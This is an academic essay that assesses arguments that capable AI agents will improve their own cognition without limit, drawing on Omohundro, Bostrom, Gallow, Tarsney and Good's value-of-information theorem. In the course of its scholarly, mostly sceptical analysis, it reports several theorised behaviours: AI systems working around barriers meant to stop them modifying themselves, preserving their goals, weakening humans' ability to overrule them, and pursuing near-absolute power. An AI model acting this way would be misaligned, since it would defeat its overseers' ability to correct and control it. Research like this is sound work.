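# Costly Thinking and the Case for Unlimited Cognitive Self-Improvement

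## The claim that capable agents will keep improving their own thinking

Cognitive self-improvement is anything an agent does to reason better or know more, from learning a single fact to rewriting its own program. An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about, so a person, an animal, a company or a computer program can be one. A well-known argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence holds that almost any capable agent will try to improve its own thinking, whatever else it wants, because good reasoning and good information help with nearly every aim. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib points to an early version from 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, in which a machine that can improve itself becomes better at improving itself, so each improvement helps it make the next. The argument doesn't require the machine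 to have feelings. Salib notes that readers can take words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors, so long as the system acts as if it had wants and fears.

Thinking also has a cost, which is whatever an agent gives up to think or learn. A chess player who studies an opening gives up an evening, and a program that searches for longer uses more electricity and ties up hardware that could have done other work. An agent that counts this cost may at some point rationally stop improving. This weakens some versions of the argument more than others, and its proponents have defended versions of noticeably different strength.

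### Goals, means and convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Money is a familiar example of an instrumental goal. If one person wants to visit her sister in Lisbon and another wants to build a boat, both have a reason to want money. A stranger could guess this without knowing either person's final goal, as long as he knew that both were moderately sensible.

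The standard account of how such people should choose is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the act makes it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take the umbrella. The theory is about how people ought to choose, and it often fails to predict how they do. Arguments about future AI still tend to use it for prediction, on the assumption that a sufficiently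 capable system will come close to choosing as it should.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The usual definition comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom writes that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says the thesis is attractive because it allows predictions about an agent whose final goals are entirely unknown, provided the agent is minimally rational about means.

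An agent can pursue a convergent goal solely as a means to its other goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Nearly everyone on a plane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere and didn't need to love buying tickets. Similarly, an agent that improves its reasoning in order to make paperclips has no reason to continue once it could make more paperclips by putting the effort elsewhere.

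### Omohundro: a change to oneself lasts

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known early case for this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI system will have "unless explicitly counteracted", and self-improvement is among the first drives he argues for.

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk the following month, with a transcript posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a robot that cares only about chess. Like any capable system, it can change its own software and hardware. A good move helps it win only one game, but a better method of finding moves helps in every later game, giving the robot what he calls "better performance forever". Even a small improvement can therefore add up, over many games, to more than any single move could bring. The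 argument is stronger for agents with a longer horizon, meaning the length of time, or number of decisions, over which an improvement can help.

Because self-modifications last, Omohundro warns that one that subtly altered the robot's goals would be a disaster by its present goals. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He does not expect outsiders to be able to stop them from improving themselves. A system denied access to its machine code will look for a way around the barrier, and one given an aversion to altering itself may build a second program to do the altered computation on its behalf. He concludes that self-improvement is "in some sense a force of nature" and cites the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion, as a parallel.

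In the talk, Omohundro also gives a reason for agents to remove their own irrationality, apart from gaining speed or skill. He appeals to a theorem, going back to John von Neumann's work in economics, that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel, and never be better off. Business rivals and competing species exploit only the irrationalities they have already found. A system that inspects its own design could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro expects it to have an incentive to eliminate them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

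That proviso takes up half a sentence, and Omohundro then assumes for the rest of the talk that all AIs want to be rational. But he included the proviso deliberately. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he describes such systems as dividing up their computing resources by the same principle as their physical ones, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the principle to memory and to the effort spent on proving theorems. Rationing thinking in this way presupposes that it uses limited resources.

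### Bostrom's shorter version

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on permanence. He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. More intelligence tends to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He would therefore expect cognitive enhancement "to emerge as an instrumental goal for many types of ..." and, for similar reasons, would expect agents to value many kinds of information.

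Bostrom pairs convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The reasoning should therefore cover an agent that counts grains of sand as well as one that cures diseases. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower might resist. People fill out their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

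Neither writer numbers his steps. Put together, and with the gaps filled in, the case for endless improvement comes to something like this:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent will usually choose better if it reasons better and knows more.
3. The agent can improve its own reasoning or knowledge, and is capable enough to see this.
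4. An improvement stays in place, and helps with later decisions as well as the present one.
5. So the agent has an instrumental reason to improve.
6. No other use of the same time, energy and materials would serve the goal better.
7. So the agent will improve.
8. After each improvement, another one is available for which all of this is true again.
9. So the agent will go on improving without limit.

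The fourth step is Omohundro's contribution. The sixth and eighth steps fill gaps in the argument, and the conclusions after them do not follow without them. An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, since it may have better reasons to do something else. Arbital illustrates the mistake of overlooking this with a traveller who could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket. That might be worth it if the alternative were staying at home, but it is a foolish plan when someone else is selling a ticket for $400. To show that agents will adopt a strategy, one has to compare it with everything else they could do, not just with doing nothing.

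The eighth step requires much more, because the comparison has to favour thinking again on every round. A sensible agent will have made its most rewarding improvements first, so later ones offer less. Good's loop has the opposite effect, since a better thinker may find the next improvement more easily than the last. Which effect is stronger depends partly on facts about the agent and its world, so reasoning about goals in general cannot settle it.

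### Three claims of different strength

The numbered steps support three separate claims, which people often run together:

- (a) Better cognition would be useful to almost any agent if it were free.
- (b) Agents will, on balance, pursue it.
- (c) Agents will pursue it without limit.

The example of the walker with the umbrella shows how the claims differ. Suppose she can get a perfectly reliable forecast before leaving. If it predicts rain, she takes the umbrella and gets 5; if it predicts sun, she leaves the umbrella behind and gets 10. Her expected utility before she hears the forecast is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 if she has to decide without it. The difference of 2 is the forecast's value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information instead of without it, before subtracting any utility lost in getting it. A free forecast would therefore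 be useful to her, consistent with claim (a). Whether she gets one depends on how much utility she would lose in doing so. She will check her phone if that loses her 0.1, but if the only way is to spend the morning learning to read weather charts, which would lose her 3, she will not. Once she has one perfect forecast, a second is worth nothing to her. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the value of information in the standard models is never negative, but is zero for information that will never affect a decision.

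In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) similarly separates three claims in his analysis of Bostrom's definition: that certain things would raise an agent's chance of realizing its goals, that agents are likely to pursue those things, and that they will pursue them to some extreme degree. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is writing about power, and only part of his argument applies to thinking. Learning calculus harms nobody, so the moral concerns that would keep an agent from robbing a bank would not keep it from learning calculus. But agents still usually care about several things at once and have to divide their resources among them, and a claim about the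 degree to which they will pursue something still needs its own argument.

Omohundro asserts both (a) and (b). His claim about eliminating all irrationalities leans towards (c), but his proviso about the resources required keeps him from being committed to improvement no matter what it takes. Arbital's article presents convergence claims as defaults that hold for the large majority of goals but allow exceptions, so they are claims of type (b) at most. Salib gives the plainest statement of (c), but as an assumption other people make. He writes that most forecasts of AI risk assume an AI able to improve itself would do so "to the maximum extent possible". He thinks this assumption is wrong, though his main objection is the danger that an improved system poses to the original, not the resources that thinking uses.

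Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh also criticise the step to (b) directly in *AI prediction case study 5*, their assessment of Omohundro's paper. They regard it as nearly certain that AI systems could develop the drives he describes, but they think the stronger thesis, that AI systems very likely would, needs assumptions for which his paper offers no real evidence. They test the thesis against human beings. Some people do work at self-improvement, as Omohundro said, but many do not, and a few have opposed it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learned and witty people were fitter to act for Satan. Others give up some of their mental ability for pleasure.

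A reader replied beneath the post that this last group is not a counterexample, because rationality is the means and pleasure is the end. Spending money on a holiday in Tahiti, the reader argued, doesn't show that the traveller never really wanted money. This seems right as a defence of Omohundro. But if agents use cognition for their ends as they use money, they can give up too much to get it, so the defence doesn't help establish (c).

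### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom's position is harder to classify, because the section of his article that argues for cognitive enhancement is mostly about the exceptions. If intelligence and knowledge require time and effort, or storage and processing, an agent "might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence". An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and be indifferent to having more. Some agents want to remain ignorant of certain facts, or do better in dealings with others if they are ignorant. Bostrom observes that all of this is common in human life.

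These concessions weaken different claims. The resources needed to acquire knowledge count only against (b) and (c), because the knowledge would still be useful if acquiring it took none. Good advisers and valued ignorance are exceptions to (a) itself, so (a) is defensible only with the word "almost" in it. An agent that already gets the right answer from an adviser gains nothing by being able to work it out, and an agent that values not knowing something would refuse the knowledge even if it took no resources to acquire.

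Bostrom also denies that an agent has any strong general reason to make its beliefs fully consistent. The usual argument for such a reason relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its older entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. An agent is 51 per cent confident that a statement is true and 51 per cent confident that it is false, although the two figures should add up to 100. If the agent is willing to bet in line with its confidence, it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent will have spent $1.02 to receive $1. A theorem shows that whenever someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets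 at those odds that guarantees a loss to one side.

Bostrom answers that an agent stands to lose little from some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker or has a policy of not betting, and it saves the effort of fixing them. The encyclopedia's main entry on Dutch book arguments supports him. The theorem establishes a loss only if somebody places the bets, the agent can always decline, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side would give the incoherent agent a sure gain. Armstrong and his co-authors add that people, who are far from coherent, fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but do not generally lose money repeatedly through blatant exploitation. Omohundro would say that a self-improving system has to consider every possible exploiter, not just those it has met. Perhaps it does, but it can notice a weakness without repairing it, and the risk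 of losing two cents to a bookmaker it will probably never meet does not justify much repair work.

In a footnote, Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent that comes to have less use for its brain. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. Because it now has less need for complex information processing, it digests part of its own brain.

The biology is more complicated than the joke. The sea squirt larva probably has only 177 neurons in its brain, according to The Transmitter's *The fox, the shrew, and you*. *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate* describes how most of them degenerate, along with most of the larva's other structures, and adult tissues replace them. The adult has a different kind of brain, which helps control how fast the animal takes in and expels water. NeuroDojo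 (2008), a neuroscience blog, quotes the biologists Mackie and Burighel as saying that adult brains are "an order of magnitude larger" than those of the larvae. The nervous system changes to suit a life without swimming, and the animal loses structures that are no longer useful enough to maintain. This change is a result of evolution and not the animal's choice, but it still counts against the assumption that a cognitive ability, once useful, stays worth having.

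Bostrom comes closest to claim (c) in two places. He thinks that, in the special case where an agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence, it would value cognitive enhancement very highly. In his discussion of resources, he also imagines a superintelligence without rivals that sends out self-replicating probes and uses what they collect to compute better plans and build stronger defences. He writes that this process "might well continue indefinitely even if it were subject to steeply declining returns", because the cost of acquiring more resources would keep falling. Even this seemingly endless improvement depends on that falling cost, since the usefulness of better plans would not be enough to sustain it.

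Bostrom therefore asserts (a), that better thinking is useful, with exceptions, and (b), that agents will pursue it, for many agents. He asserts nothing as general as (c), that they will pursue it without limit. He names the downsides without estimating how large they are or how often they outweigh the gain, so we can't tell from his article what a typical capable agent would do. If thinking took no time or resources, it would be hard to resist inferring (b) from (a) and (c) from (b). Which of the three claims still holds when thinking does use them?

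## Why a useful improvement may not be worth pursuing

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence already contains the step from (a), that better thinking would be useful, to (b), that agents will on balance pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the definition's claim about what would be valuable for an agent to have from its claim about what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

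We can predict how an agent will behave only from the second half. Gallow complains that people blur the two when they say that an AI "will be incentivised" to do something, which can mean either. The first half is very easy to establish, because any ability is worth having if the agent gives up nothing to get it. By that standard, the ability to dance the Macarena is worth having, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will dance it.

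Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal in one example is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow argues that it would be irrational for Sia to enhance her own cognition first, since that would only delay the delivery. This is slightly too strong, because a second spent planning the route might save ten minutes on the road. But the example does show that Sia shouldn't pursue an improvement that takes more time than it saves, and on a trip to the grocery store most improvements would.

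### Would improvement be cheap for a superintelligence?

Some people have told Gallow that the comparison with human beings fails because improving itself would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs us, so it would be more willing to do it. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs will be low is assuming something about her goals. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to be a reason to avoid such assumptions.

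This answer is only partly right, because an agent can lose something by spending time or energy even if it doesn't mind spending them. Suppose Sia wants only to calculate digits of pi. If she spends an hour of computing time on redesigning herself, she gives up the digits she could have calculated in that hour. The same is true of any goal that more computing would serve. So we can expect most agents to give up something when they think, for much the same reasons that we expect thinking to help them. There are exceptions in both cases. If Sia has to wait an hour for a delivery and has power to spare, she gives up almost nothing by thinking for that hour.

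Gallow has a stronger case about how much Sia gives up to redesign herself. Suppose Sia calculates a million digits an hour and needs ten hours for a redesign, so she gives up ten million digits. A later, faster Sia calculates a billion digits an hour and needs only one hour, so she gives up a billion. The second redesign takes a tenth of the time, but she gives up a hundred times as many of the digits she wants. It may still be worth doing, since a 10 per cent gain in speed also brings the faster machine more digits. But the reply then depends on how large the gains are, and we can't infer their size from the claim that intelligence lets an agent do things with few resources.

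### Drawing goals at random

Bostrom says only that agents are likely to pursue the convergent means, so a few odd cases can't refute him. Gallow therefore draws Sia's goals at random and asks which acts they favour. He represents a goal as a function that gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies her. A world here is a whole course of history, including what Sia does as well as what comes of it, so she may care about the route as well as the result. Gallow then makes three assumptions about the draw:

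- We expect no world to satisfy her better than any other.
- She is as likely to rate a world some amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how she rates some worlds tells us nothing about how she rates the others.

Sia is perfectly rational and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a deliberately weak sense, if Sia has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts.

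His Proposition 1 is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. He notes that this doesn't threaten Bostrom's argument, because the goals on one side might still be far more probable. But Proposition 3 shows that a random goal is exactly as likely to favour one act as the other. Every goal has an equally probable mirror image, in which the worlds Sia rated above average are below average by the same amount, and this reverses her preference. So if we know nothing else about her, she is as likely to favour improving herself as not.

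With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come top. Gallow adds the assumption that Sia's ratings of worlds all follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about her expected utility for an act *A* then has the standard deviation

$$\sigma_A = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where *P<sub>A</sub>(W)* is the probability of world *W* if she does *A*. An act that is certain to lead to one world has the full spread σ. An act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability has a spread of only 0.71σ, because good and bad ratings tend to average out. To come top, an act usually needs an unusually high rating, so acts with a wide spread come top more often. They also come bottom more often. If Sia has one certain act and two coin-flips to choose from, all leading to different worlds, she picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and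 each coin-flip about 32 per cent.

This is the first of the three biases Gallow finds, a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He thinks that, if anything, it counts against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't know in advance which choices she will make once she is smarter. This argument is somewhat odd, because more intelligence often makes the result more certain even though the steps towards it become harder to predict. If you ask a grandmaster to take over your chess game, you can't predict the moves, but you can be more confident of winning. In Gallow's model the steps matter as much as the result, because Sia can have strong and unrelated preferences about every detail of history.

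### Decisions with several stages

Most of the benefits of self-improvement come later, so a fair test must involve multi-stage decisions. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make these, and Gallow covers two views. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do at each later stage and treats those choices as fixed. A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it.

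Gallow explains the difference with a game played by Sia, who now wants only paperclips. Yesterday we analysed her program and predicted, without error, whether she would hand over one paperclip at the second stage. If we predicted that she would, we gave her 100. At the first stage, she can pay us 90 paperclips not to tell her the prediction. At the second, she chooses whether to hand one over. Suppose Sia always does whatever she would be most glad to learn she had done. If she knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip only leaves her with one fewer, so she won't do it. We will have foreseen this, so she finishes with nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, handing one over is good news, because it means she has the 100. A sophisticated Sia therefore pays 90 to stay ignorant, hands over one and finishes with 9. A resolute Sia lets us tell her, hands over one anyway and finishes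 with 99. Gallow uses the game only to introduce the two views, but it also shows that an agent can rationally pay to avoid free information.

He finds two more biases in decisions like these, whichever way Sia chooses. One is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If her ratings of the prizes all follow the same bell curve, she will take the first prize only when it is her favourite of the ten, so nine times out of ten she will wait.

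The other is towards keeping her present goals. If she changes them, she will end up choosing *a*, but if she keeps them, she can choose between *a* and *b* later. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds instead of only one, so she keeps them about two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

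The bias towards more choices favours acts with more decisions after them, so it doesn't necessarily favour cognitive enhancement. A cleverer agent can think of more things to do and is better at making decisions, but whether enhancement leads to more decisions or fewer depends on her situation. Gallow shows how far the bias can depart from common sense. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Most of the available plans start with a round of roulette, so a resolute Sia with random goals will probably play.

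Even a real bias may have little effect. Gallow says that if you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to pick either.

### A world with a million steps

A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of his models includes an act that is recognisably an improvement, which is what Bostrom was talking about. The commenter suggested a world that lasts for a million time steps, whose state at any moment is a list of a thousand numbers. At each step the agent can make a small edit to the list. It can also do something analogous to enhancing its cognition, improving its technology or gaining resources, to gain more control over the list later. The commenter thought it clear that the vast majority of random goals would favour improving early and using the extra control afterwards.

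Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what would happen in this world. More plans might begin with an improvement, which would favour improving, but those plans would also leave more to chance. He was sure only that random goals are as likely to favour any one complete plan as any other.

The commenter replied that this is the wrong comparison. One plan might consist of a million edits that each change a number by 0.01, and another of one improvement followed by 999,999 edits of 0.1. Each plan can be better than the other for half of random goals, even if the best of all plans nearly always begins with an improvement. To exclude Gallow's biases, the commenter assumed a fully predictable world in which an improvement doesn't change the number of available actions.

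The commenter is right that an even split between whole plans doesn't determine the first move. But on Gallow's assumptions, convergence still fails in the new world. If every plan leads to a different history, Sia's ratings of those histories are independent and follow the same bell curve, and equally many plans begin with each action, then the best plan is equally likely to begin with any action. The commenter gets a different answer by drawing goals from a distribution in which similar states of the world can get similar ratings. Larger edits help an agent with such a goal because they let it push the world further in a good direction.

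The dispute therefore depends on Gallow's third assumption, that ratings are independent. Other readers of the draft also singled out this assumption as unrealistic, and they seem to be right. An agent could in principle love a world with a million paperclips and detest one with a million and one, but such an agent would be unusual.

The commenter's world makes improvement easy to justify, since it takes only one step out of a million, and how far a long horizon can justify improvement is a separate question. The commenter also notes that modelling intelligence properly would require a bounded agent, one that can't work everything out. Gallow's Sia calculates every expected utility perfectly, so she could gain from new information but not from better reasoning. His results therefore don't directly test the value of better reasoning, which is half of what cognitive self-improvement is supposed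 to provide.

### Knowledge as a form of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a stronger argument for (a), without assuming independence. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can bring about, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. The agent's goals are again drawn at random, but the draw only has to treat all outcomes alike, leave every kind of goal possible, and ensure that the agent cares about something.

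On this account, information is a kind of power, and so is cognitive enhancement, to the extent that it lets an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. For example, without a forecast, the walker can take her umbrella and be sure of staying dry but encumbered, or leave it and accept a 60 per cent chance of a soaking and a 40 per cent chance of walking dry with her hands free. A forecast leaves her both options, because she can ignore it, and adds a new lottery with a 60 per cent chance of being dry but encumbered and a 40 per cent chance of being dry with her hands free.

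Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some others. If the first position's range of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first.

An agent that would gain from a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it, but how much depends on its goals. The forecast raised the walker's expected utility from 5 to 7, so to get it she would accept up to a 29 per cent risk of a soaking, which has a utility of 0. A second walker barely minds carrying an umbrella and gives it a utility of 9.9. The forecast raises her expected utility only from 9.9 to 9.94, so she would accept a risk of at most about 0.4 per cent. If getting the forecast carried a 5 per cent risk of a soaking, only the first walker would pursue it, though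 both want it.

Using time or other resources for self-improvement can also make some lotteries unavailable. If Sia stops to improve her route-finding, she may become better at nearly every later delivery, but she can no longer get this quart of milk to the customer in five minutes. Each position then offers some lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and asks whether a looser measure of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. He proves that no measure can do this unless we know more about where the agents' goals come from.

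His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 25 per cent. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome should choose the first position, which is certain to satisfy it, because the second gives it only about a 92 per cent chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11. So neither position is more powerful for every goal. The same applies to knowledge: it is useful to know which mushrooms are poisonous and where truffles grow, but which is worth more effort to learn depends on whether you want to eat safely or get rich.

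An agent's choices are easier to predict when it could get close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve an agent's goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it might accept large sacrifices and risks if it could otherwise achieve little. This fits Bostrom's special case of an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence. We can infer much less about an agent with many strong rivals, which can't hope for anything like absolute power and may lose a lot by trying. Even an agent with a real chance might decline if its prospects were already very good or the sacrifices were very large.

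### How much, and compared with what?

Sharadin concludes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only *rather than* some other act. Promoting a goal is naturally understood as making it more likely, which requires an alternative to compare the act with. Doing nothing doesn't always work as that alternative. If a job applicant will be hired only by sitting still, then sitting still clearly promotes the goal of being hired, but it can't make being hired more likely than sitting still does.

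Sharadin applies this to resources. Many goals don't favour acquiring an extreme amount of them over a moderate amount. Sharadin could buy a stick of gum at the corner store just as easily with $1 as with $1 million. Almost any goal favours an extreme amount over none, but that matters only if those are the only two options.

The same argument applies to thinking. For almost any goal, being able to reason is better than not being able to, but a capable agent can already reason, so the relevant comparison for (b) is between making the next improvement and getting on with the job. A defender of convergence might reply that the million dollars helps a little, since the price of gum may have gone up, but a reason that slight won't persuade anyone to earn a million dollars before buying gum. Sharadin suspects that most of the convergent reasons Bostrom has in mind are real but very weak.

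How much a reason weighs depends on what else the agent cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an act which helps with one of an agent's final goals may not help with the whole set. Before we can conclude that the agent will probably act this way, we need assumptions about which goals are in the set and how much each one counts. Thorstad's example is self-preservation, which could conflict with respect for what people want. In the paper on power-seeking, Thorstad presents this kind of objection as an extension of Gallow's and adds that some of the missing assumptions may concern how a system is built.

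Some writers who take convergence seriously accept that the strength of an incentive matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that AI systems might want power to some extent without wanting it enough to destroy humanity for it, much as a state can seek power and still care a little about people in other states. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that almost any AI system with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken people's ability to overrule it, and that this argument doesn't assume goals are drawn at random. But Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

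There is rarely any doubt that cognitive self-improvement would help an agent. How much the agent would gain overall depends on how much better its later decisions would be and on what else it could have done with the same time and computing power. We can't infer either from the fact that it has a goal.

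## When a rational agent stops gathering information and thinking

The value of a piece of information depends partly on how reliable it is. Suppose an agent has to choose between a safe payment of 60 and a sealed box that is equally likely to contain 100 or nothing, with all amounts in units of utility. The box is worth 50 on average, so the agent should take the 60. Now a perfectly reliable informant offers to look in the box and say what is there. Half the time the box will be full and the agent will take it for 100, and half the time it will be empty and the agent will take the 60. That averages 80, so the information is worth 20. If the informant charges 25, the agent should decline, because it would finish with 55 on average, which is less than the 60 it can get without asking.

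An informant who is right only 80 per cent of the time is worth 10. After hearing "full", the agent should be 80 per cent confident that the box contains 100, so the box is worth 80 and the agent should take it. After hearing "empty", it should take the safe payment of 60. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is 70, which is 10 more than the safe payment. An informant who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing. Hearing "full" would raise the value of the box from 50 to 60, which only equals the safe payment, so the agent would gain nothing by listening.

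Each percentage point of the informant's reliability above 60 per cent is worth 0.5, so an informant who is always right is worth 20. The agent can't gain more than that on this decision, no matter how many experts it hires or how much it improves its own methods.

### Good's theorem

Bostrom noted that the value of information is never negative in the standard models. I. J. Good, who had described the self-improving machine two years earlier, proved this for free information in a three-page note of 1967. As Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good's answer is that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by looking at the extra evidence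 first. The proof takes five steps:

1. The agent lists the possible results of looking and gives each a probability. Exactly one of them will turn out to be true.
2. If it decides without looking, it has to choose one act to cover all the possible results.
3. If it looks first, it can choose a different act for each result.
4. Whatever the result, the best act given that result is at least as good as the act the agent would have chosen without looking.
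5. Since this is so for every result, it is also so for the average over all of them.

In symbols, if *E<sub>k</sub>* is a possible result and *A<sub>j</sub>* an available act,

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of deciding now. They are equal only when the same act would be best whatever the result, as with the informant who is right 60 per cent of the time.

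Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise the nation's total after-tax income can impose one tax regime everywhere, or it can give each state the regime that is best for that state. The second policy does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well for the whole country.

Others had found versions of the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched one in an unpublished note in the 1920s, the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. The theorem is the best argument, at least for information, for (a), the claim that almost any agent would find better cognition useful if it were free.

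### What the theorem assumes

The proof is valid, but it needs several assumptions:

- Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow take this to exclude any loss of money, time or opportunity, so the theorem doesn't tell anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it.
- The agent is certain that it will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from an experiment and then picks the worst available act.
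- Looking changes nothing else that matters. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when the time comes to use it, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.
- The choice to look has no bearing on what the agent is trying to find out.
- The agent can tell exactly what it has learned.
- The agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

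The fourth assumption can fail when someone has predicted what the agent will do. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails for agents who do whatever they would be most glad to learn they had done, like Sia when she gave up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case that doesn't depend on this way of choosing. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. You think the two are equally likely, so if you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which by your estimate before looking is worth only 50 cents.

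Ahmed and Salow's counterexample to the fifth assumption is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. You can see where it points only to within one place on either side. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. You end up favoring the wrong answer wherever the hand points. If you could pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar, looking would lead you to buy the losing bet every time, so you would do better not to look and not to bet. The example works only if you can't tell precisely what you have learned, since otherwise you could infer that the hand was on the middle number. Philosophers disagree about whether your own evidence can be unclear to you in this way.

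Wheeler reports the common view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. This view fits another of Schwarz's cases, in which a reader learns who the villain is before choosing whether to read a crime novel, and so loses the suspense. It fits the clock case less well, since there the agent loses money by acting on its evidence. But these cases are too unusual to threaten a claim about almost any agent.

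The first and last assumptions are more serious because they are false of every real agent. Good himself said that his result holds "provided that the cost is negligible". Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) opens with a remark by Savage about the last assumption. Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with expected utility theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

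### Choosing a program and paying for it

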